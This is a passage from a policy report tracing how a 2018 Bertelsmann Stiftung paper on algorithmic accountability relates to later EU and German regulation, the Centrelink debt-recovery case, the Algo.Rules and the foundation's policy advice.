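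"Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen" proposed labelling training data with its origin, type, foreseeable biases and limits of use. A research team led by Timnit Gebru had already tried out such "datasheets" on real datasets in 2018. Labels also make it possible to restrict where a system is used. Medical software trained on one population, for example, should not be used to diagnose another until someone has checked that the two are alike in the relevant respects. However, labels do not remove bias, and their accuracy depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever collected the data.

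### May researchers look?

External testers often need to collect data automatically or use fake accounts, which most platforms prohibit in their terms of use. In the United States, researchers feared prosecution under a 1986 law against computer fraud. Krüger and Lischka welcomed a January 2018 federal appeals court ruling that breaking such terms was not a crime. In 2020, a federal court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by researchers who study online discrimination. In Germany, Krüger and Lischka worried that a proposed offence of "digital trespass" could cover the same kind of research.

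A platform can also stop research without a criminal prosecution. AlgorithmWatch later used another browser extension to study Instagram, but ended the project in 2021 after Facebook, Instagram's owner, complained that it broke the terms of use. Facebook denied having threatened to sue, but a small organisation could hardly afford to risk a lawsuit.

Krüger and Lischka base their argument for a right of access partly on a 2015 study of Facebook's news feed. The researchers, all Facebook employees, concluded that users' own choices had more influence than the algorithm on which political posts they saw. They examined only heavy users who stated their political views, about 2% of all users, and nobody outside the company could analyse the data.

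The EU's Digital Services Act now gives outsiders much of what they lacked in 2018. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority can also request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections. This is again a form of qualified transparency, because a company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets, and researchers may have to work in a secure environment. In December 2025, the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

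These powers have two weaknesses by the standards of the 2018 paper. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, who therefore have a reason not to offend them. More importantly, the Digital Services Act does not give researchers access to hiring software, credit scores or benefits systems. Krüger and Lischka cared most about systems like these and treated commercial platforms as a side issue. The AI Act gives supervisory authorities access to documents about such systems, but it gives independent researchers no comparable right.

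### What Centrelink showed about watchdogs

Giving outsiders access to a system does not guarantee that anyone will inspect it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years although anyone could read the code, and one full-time employee did most of the maintenance. Krüger and Lischka concluded that watchdog groups need money for staff, test databases and lawsuits. They had an interest in this conclusion, since the Bertelsmann Stiftung was funding AlgorithmWatch, but their best example came from Australia and had no connection to the foundation.

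Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, used software to look for people it had overpaid and automatically send them demands for repayment. Krüger and Lischka report at least 20,000 wrong results in the first round, which people had to fight for months. Organisations representing those affected collected cases and took them to the media.

The software's main flaw was that it spread yearly income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and rightly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide her yearly income of A$26,000 by 26, assume she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt she did not owe. People could discover this without the source code by comparing the letters with payslips.

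The scheme continued after the paper appeared, until late 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A class action followed, and the judge who approved the settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The watchdog groups had found the fault early, but it took lawsuits to stop the scheme and get the money back.

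### From individual objections to collective action

The GDPR lets people who face a fully automated decision ask for a human to review it, state their view and contest the result. Krüger and Lischka wanted collective rights as well. They cite the legal scholar Gerald Spindler, who argued that individuals have too little incentive and information to sue over data protection. Discrimination is also hard for individuals to challenge, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and not the pattern across many decisions that would serve as evidence.

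"Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen" proposes a collective action right (*Verbandsklagerecht*), which allows an association or agency to sue on behalf of a group. It refers to two powers proposed for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency in a 2016 evaluation of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. The first would let the agency ask a court to declare a practice unlawful when no specific victim was known, and victims could later use the ruling as evidence. The second would let the agency challenge a practice with the agreement of those affected, without claiming damages for them. This second power would suit biased hiring software because a court could examine the software itself and not only one applicant's rejection.

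Since then, a 2023 German law has allowed consumer associations to sue companies for payments to groups of consumers. The anti-discrimination agency has gained less. The government's reform bill would set up a conciliation body at the agency to examine cases and propose settlements. The federal family ministry says the bill mainly carries out EU requirements and would also extend the deadline for claims from two months to four (BMBFSFJ, 2026).

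According to the Deutscher Frauenrat (2026), an umbrella group of women's organisations, the underlying EU directive lets states choose among three powers for such agencies: suing on behalf of victims, supporting them in proceedings, or suing in the public interest. Under the bill, the agency could assist claimants in court but could not sue. The Frauenrat welcomes the assistance and the conciliation but does not think they can replace effective legal protection. Another Bundestag paper describes collective enforcement, especially a right for associations to sue, as central to the reform.

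The Bundestag's *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about the bill at a committee hearing on 5 October. Later that month, von Stosch (2026) judged in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* that the bill would only partly achieve its aims. The criticism seems justified on the point that mattered to Krüger and Lischka. Longer deadlines and help in court benefit people who already suspect discrimination, but software can disadvantage thousands of people without any of them noticing.

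### One agency or many supervisors?

Krüger and Lischka also considered who should supervise algorithmic systems for the state. A central agency would have seven tasks:

- follow technical developments and fields of use
- assess risks that cut across sectors
- classify systems, for example by complexity and potential harm
- identify those that need audits, certification or a ban
- oversee the proper use of data
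- develop standards for security, research and use
- regulate liability and review procedures

Most of the writers that "Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen" cites imagined an advisory body, but the American lawyer Andrew Tutt wanted an agency that would have to approve dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them.

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch who also commented on the paper before publication, argued for using existing supervisors instead. Germany's authorities for finance and medicines already know their fields, and someone who checks software for drug development, for example, has to understand what drugs do. Krüger and Lischka wanted a central agency for overarching tasks and more expertise within the sector authorities, though they expected the state to have trouble recruiting people whom companies could pay more.

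The paper also warned against "over-hasty regulation". The state should first find out which sectors use algorithmic systems, who already supervises them and where the gaps are. This was sensible when nobody had such an overview, but waiting has drawbacks too. The paper itself quotes the legal scholar Mario Martini, who points out that learning software keeps changing, so a court ruling two years after a discriminatory decision comes too late.

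In New York, even taking stock of the systems proved hard. The city's law only created the task force that Julia Powles had doubted, whose job was to recommend procedures, although Krüger and Lischka write that the city required automated decisions and recommendations to be reviewable and auditable. The task force's members complained that the city would not give them the information they needed about its systems, and their report of November 2019 contained general recommendations but no assessment of individual systems. The city then created a post for an official to oversee algorithms, but the next mayor abolished it. A more lasting result is a 2022 law requiring city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use.

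Germany is combining the two models. Under the federal government's legislation to implement the AI Act, the main supervisor is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications, post, energy and railways. It coordinates the other authorities and advises companies. The financial regulator remains responsible for AI in banking and insurance, and existing product authorities remain responsible for AI in their fields. An independent chamber within the Network Agency is to handle sensitive areas such as policing, migration and the courts.

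In most of the listed high-risk fields, including hiring and education, providers will assess for themselves whether their systems comply, and the authorities will check afterwards. This is close to the division of labour Krüger and Lischka had in mind, but far from Tutt's approval agency.

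## Did the paper shape Algo.Rules and policy advice?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung could publish standards itself, though it could not create a supervisory agency or give associations a right to sue. In the German preface to Krüger and Lischka's paper, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt wrote that the foundation wanted to help develop and test selected proposals. Ten months later, in March 2019, the foundation and the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab published the Algo.Rules, nine rules for designing algorithmic systems. The rules have much in common with the paper, but the project's own documents link the two only loosely.

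### How the rules came about

Work on the rules began with an expert workshop in May 2018, the month the German paper appeared. The organisers then consulted 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and research over the summer, according to the project's website, Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*. A second workshop in the autumn covered how to put the rules into practice, and at the end of the year anyone could comment online. At the launch, the Ethics of Algorithms project (called reframe[Tech] since 2022) counted 400 participants. The figure on the website was later almost 500. Both figures combine workshop guests with people who answered an online survey, so they are a poor measure of how much participants changed the text.

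The website lists two studies as the theoretical groundwork for the rules, and neither is Krüger and Lischka's paper. The first, Rohde's *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018), compares three sets of principles from the English-speaking debate to draw lessons for a German set.

The policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery had published seven principles. Rohde liked that they covered the whole process, from collecting data to handling complaints, and addressed policymakers and users as well as programmers. But the council only recommended what people "should" do and gave companies no reason to comply when, for example, thorough testing would delay a product launch.

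The 23 Asilomar principles came from a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Rohde found many of them too vague to guide anyone. For example, one is that there should be "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, and few of the others specify who has to act.

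Rohde thought the five FAT/ML principles were the most practical because they come with questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch.

Krüger and Lischka had already cited all three documents and called FAT/ML's approach "quite promising". Both they and Rohde recommended something "process-based", but they meant different things by it. Krüger and Lischka meant duties about how people design a system rather than the results it must achieve, while Rohde meant that everyone involved in the process shares responsibility, whatever their profession. The Algo.Rules fit both meanings, since they set formal duties without moral norms and apply to everyone from the executive who orders a system to the clerk who uses it.

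The second study examined established professional codes such as the Hippocratic oath and the German Press Code. Krüger and Lischka had asked for this kind of analysis, so if their paper influenced the rules, it most plausibly did so through this study. The project says the study showed how much a code's success depends on participation, and gives this as its reason for consulting so widely. But in July 2018 the study was still forthcoming and the consultation had already begun, so the finding probably confirmed a decision the organisers had already made.

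Personal links also connect the paper to Algo.Rules. Krüger and Lischka thank Philipp Otto for his critical comments and cite his work several times, including his idea of a European data pool. Otto founded iRights.Lab and appears on the Algo.Rules website as its contact. Carla Hustedt, who shared responsibility for publishing the English edition of the paper, was the foundation's contact for the rules. Rohde's preface, signed by Müller-Eiselt, lists the paper among the project's recent work and announces the cooperation with iRights.Lab in the next paragraph. The people behind the rules therefore knew the paper well, but any claim that they took a particular rule from it is an inference.

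### What carried over and what did not

The final text of the *Algo.Rules*, dated 7 March 2019, covers systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society. The website recommends identifying such systems with the criteria from an earlier paper in the project, by Vieth and Wagner. The table below matches each rule with the closest idea in Krüger and Lischka's paper, based on similar content rather than citations.

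| Algo.Rule | Closest idea in the 2018 paper | Main difference in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Public skills, ethics in professional training | Concerns staff who build, run or choose systems |
| 2. Define responsibilities | FAT/ML's principle of responsibility | A person or organisation must always answer for the effects |
| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | Matrix of interests, impact assessment | No duty to publish the assessment or consult affected groups |
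| 4. Guarantee security | Security as a general challenge, without its own profile | Tests before and during use |
| 5. Provide labelling | Duty to inform affected people | Covers predictions as well as decisions |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | Explanations, information about data | Developers must check whether a simpler system would do |
| 7. Safeguard manageability | Legal bans on systems that nobody can adequately check | Operators should themselves refrain from using such systems |
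| 8. Monitor impact | Algorithm audits, qualified transparency | Outside audits should be possible, with protection for business secrets |
| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | Individual objections, collective action right | Organisations may request information, but gain no right to sue |

The Algo.Rules include most of the paper's ideas about documentation and checking in some form, but none of its four proposals on the diversity of systems. They reduce the collective action right to a sentence under rule 9, which lets organisations ask for an explanation in their own legitimate interest or on someone's behalf. They omit the central agency, public funding for watchdogs and legal protection for outside researchers.

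Their different audiences explain much of this. Krüger and Lischka end their paper with 20 recommendations. Fifteen are addressed to legislators, six of them to legislators alone. The Algo.Rules are addressed to organisations and their staff. A company can record its goals and answer complaints, but it cannot change the law on who may sue it, and it has no reason to help competitors enter the market.

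This explanation does not hold for procurement or participation. The rules expressly address people who commission systems, so they could have specified what authorities should demand in a tender. Any operator could also invite affected people to help choose a system's goal, as Krüger and Lischka wanted, but Rule 1 recommends only that exchange between disciplines stay open to them.

If New York had followed all nine rules in its school allocation, it would have recorded that the software should satisfy as many preferences as possible, explained the procedure to families and checked that it worked. It would also have had to consider the risk of discrimination, and might have noticed that pupils with weak grades were ending up at weak schools. But no rule would have required the city to ask families whether the software should pursue a different goal.

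Fairness also has a modest place in the Algo.Rules. It was one of FAT/ML's five principles, and Rohde thought the ethical use of systems deserved its own criterion. The Algo.Rules treat discrimination as a risk that the impact assessment must take into account, but set no standard for how much is unacceptable. The project presents the absence of moral norms as a strength because it makes the rules usable in different cultures. But without such norms, two organisations can follow the same rules and reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is acceptable.

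### From rules to working practice

Algo.Rules acknowledges that many earlier sets of criteria failed because their makers neglected implementation or could not carry out their plans for it. The project therefore produced guides for particular groups. One of these, Puntschuh and Fetic's *Algo.Rules* (2020), is for developers and their managers. The German version, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, begins with a test of how much harm a system could do and how much people depend on it. Developers have to ask, for example, whether a person checks the output, whether those affected can avoid the system without being disadvantaged, and whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision. The guide then provides checklists for each rule.

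The guide deliberately gives no detailed path for implementation, because the right steps depend on the team and the system. It suggests that teams start with whichever rule promises a "quick win", but stresses that the rules achieve their purpose only as a whole. Its arguments for adopting them are largely commercial: fewer costly mistakes, more loyal customers and an advantage in recruiting developers. These arguments may persuade a company with competitors, but they are weaker for a job centre, whose clients cannot go elsewhere.

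The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*, a guide for public authorities, followed in December 2020. It describes 11 roles and breaks a project into 22 steps, from planning to operation. It also restores some of what the rules had omitted. Authorities are to identify and involve affected groups at the planning stage, and staff who understand the technology can write ethical requirements into the call for tenders. The guide applies two of Krüger and Lischka's proposals to individual projects, where they need no new law.

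The guide illustrates its advice throughout with three real systems: software that estimated the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria, crime forecasts for the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, and Bobbi, a chatbot that answers questions about Berlin's public services. It does not present them as systems built according to the Algo.Rules. On its website, last revised before the guide appeared, the project was still inviting suggestions for applications on which to test the rules, and called concrete implementation the "next and most important step". These documents show that the project consulted people and published guidance, but not that an authority or company changed a system as a result.

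### Vague and unenforced?

Before the Algo.Rules existed, Rohde had already made the two main criticisms of voluntary principles, that they are too abstract to follow and that nothing happens to those who ignore them. The rules replaced most of the "should" that Rohde disliked with "must", but they still can't be enforced. They are also vague in places. Rule 6 requires that a system's decisions "must always be comprehensible", but does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be. Read strictly, it would exclude large language models from any important decision, since nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. A lenient reader might accept a page of general information about the model.

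The foundation largely accepted the first criticism. Its *From principles to practice* concedes that a lack of specific and verifiable principles undermines ethical guidelines. The foundation responded with a measurement scheme, which it published in April 2020 with VDE, a German association that develops technical standards. Researchers from several universities and iRights.Lab helped write it. The scheme has three parts.

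The first is a label modelled on the energy label for household appliances. It rates a system separately on transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, so a good rating for privacy cannot hide a poor one for justice.

The second part, the VCIO model, determines the ratings. The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables, and each level makes the one before it more concrete. In an invented example, the value might be transparency and a criterion might be that people know a system is evaluating them. The indicator would be the question of when the operator tells them. The observables would be "before the decision", "with the decision", "only on request" and "never". An inspector can check which is true, and each answer leads to a different rating.

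The third part is a matrix that sorts systems into five classes by the intensity of the possible harm and people's dependence on the decision. Systems in class 0 need no regulation, and nobody should use AI for tasks in class 4. For the classes in between, someone has to set minimum ratings, which would be higher for a medical procedure than for an industrial process. This goes further than Vieth and Wagner, who had refused to attach consequences to any particular score. The scheme also brings back justice as a value, which the Algo.Rules had left out because they contained no moral norms.

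This is a serious reply to the charge of vagueness, although the foundation noted that nobody had yet tested the scheme. It does less to address enforcement. The energy label works partly because EU law obliges manufacturers to display it, so buyers can see even which refrigerators waste electricity. The ethics label would be voluntary, and a company expecting a poor rating would probably not use it. The project's broader defence is that the rules were meant only as one strategy among several and to support the enforcement of existing law. That is fair, but it means the rules depend on the legislation that Krüger and Lischka had mostly been writing about.

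Technical standards can connect the two. In 2022, VDE published a voluntary specification for describing the trustworthiness of AI systems that uses the VCIO model, so at least this part of the work was used outside the foundation. In the same year, Lajla Fetic of the Bertelsmann Stiftung helped lead the group on "sociotechnical systems" for the second edition of Germany's roadmap for AI standards. In an article that reframe[Tech] republished, she argued that the AI Act's requirements would depend on the standards that spell them out, and that companies dominated the committees writing them. Few civil society groups could afford to take part. She wanted public money and expert help for them, much as Krüger and Lischka had wanted funding for watchdogs. Her article does not mention the Algo.Rules, so it is linked to them only through Fetic herself and the shared theme.

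### The paper's ideas in policy advice

Krüger and Lischka took their four action areas to a wider audience themselves. Krüger and Lischka, in *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, presented them in a 2018 volume on algorithms in the state and society. The closest successor, however, is a book by Jörg Dräger, then on the foundation's board, and Ralph Müller-Eiselt. It appeared in German in 2019 and in English in 2020 as *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung summarises its four solutions, which follow the same order as the paper's areas:

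| Area in the 2018 paper | Solution in the book |
|---|---|
| Goals | A broad public debate about where and for what purpose society uses algorithms |
| Implementation | Effective control, with decisions that people can recognise, check and contest |
| Diversity | Competition between systems, and better access to data |
| General conditions | Competence among citizens, developers and the state |

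Coincidence is very unlikely here, because Müller-Eiselt was jointly responsible for publishing the paper and co-wrote its preface, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) credits Carla Hustedt as a contributor to the book. The book also supports the explanation that what the Algo.Rules left out depended on their audience. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt were writing for the public and for politicians, and one of their four solutions is diversity, which the rules omit.

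The book proposes less supervision than the paper, which called for a central agency alongside stronger sector authorities. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt rejected a separate algorithm law and routine inspection of every algorithm, and preferred to strengthen bodies such as the financial and medicines regulators. Their central agency would mainly help the public administration build up skills, making it much weaker than one that classifies systems and decides which of them need an audit or a ban.

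The foundation also advised on particular fields. It documented an expert workshop on hiring software in the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Algorithmische Analyse- und Entscheidungssysteme in der Personalgewinnung (“Robo Recruiting”)*, and its *Wie Algorithmen verständlich werden* offers policymakers recommendations on making decisions intelligible. *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Kurz, Peissner and colleagues, 2022) lists Fetic among the partners in a federal labour ministry dialogue about AI at work. Her participation shows that the project had access to official discussions, though not what effect it had there.

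Claims about influence on official bodies need particular care because many people were making similar proposals. The VDE group's label drew on more than 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines. If the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI or an EU body asked for transparency, the idea could have come from almost any of them. The EU's expert group on AI published its own draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, three months before the Algo.Rules. A copy of the rules is on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, but this does not show that the Commission endorsed them.

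In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels of risk for algorithmic systems, with a ban at the top. The VDE matrix, which came half a year later, looks very similar, but a common source is more likely than influence in either direction. The computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had published a risk matrix in early 2019, and the foundation's guide for developers cites it as the basis of its own test. Krüger and Lischka had relied on Zweig's earlier work for their account of audits in the 2018 paper. The ideas probably spread through Zweig, who worked with several institutions, and the 2018 paper was one of the places where they appeared.

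In September 2022, the Ethics of Algorithms project became "reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good", which says it aims to reduce the risks of algorithms and encourage their use in the public interest. The second aim resembles Krüger and Lischka's proposals for non-commercial systems. In 2025, the foundation and the think tank Open Future published a white paper calling for "public AI", meaning publicly supported computing power, data and models as an alternative to the large technology companies. This is close to the 2018 paper's third action area, which the Algo.Rules had dropped entirely.
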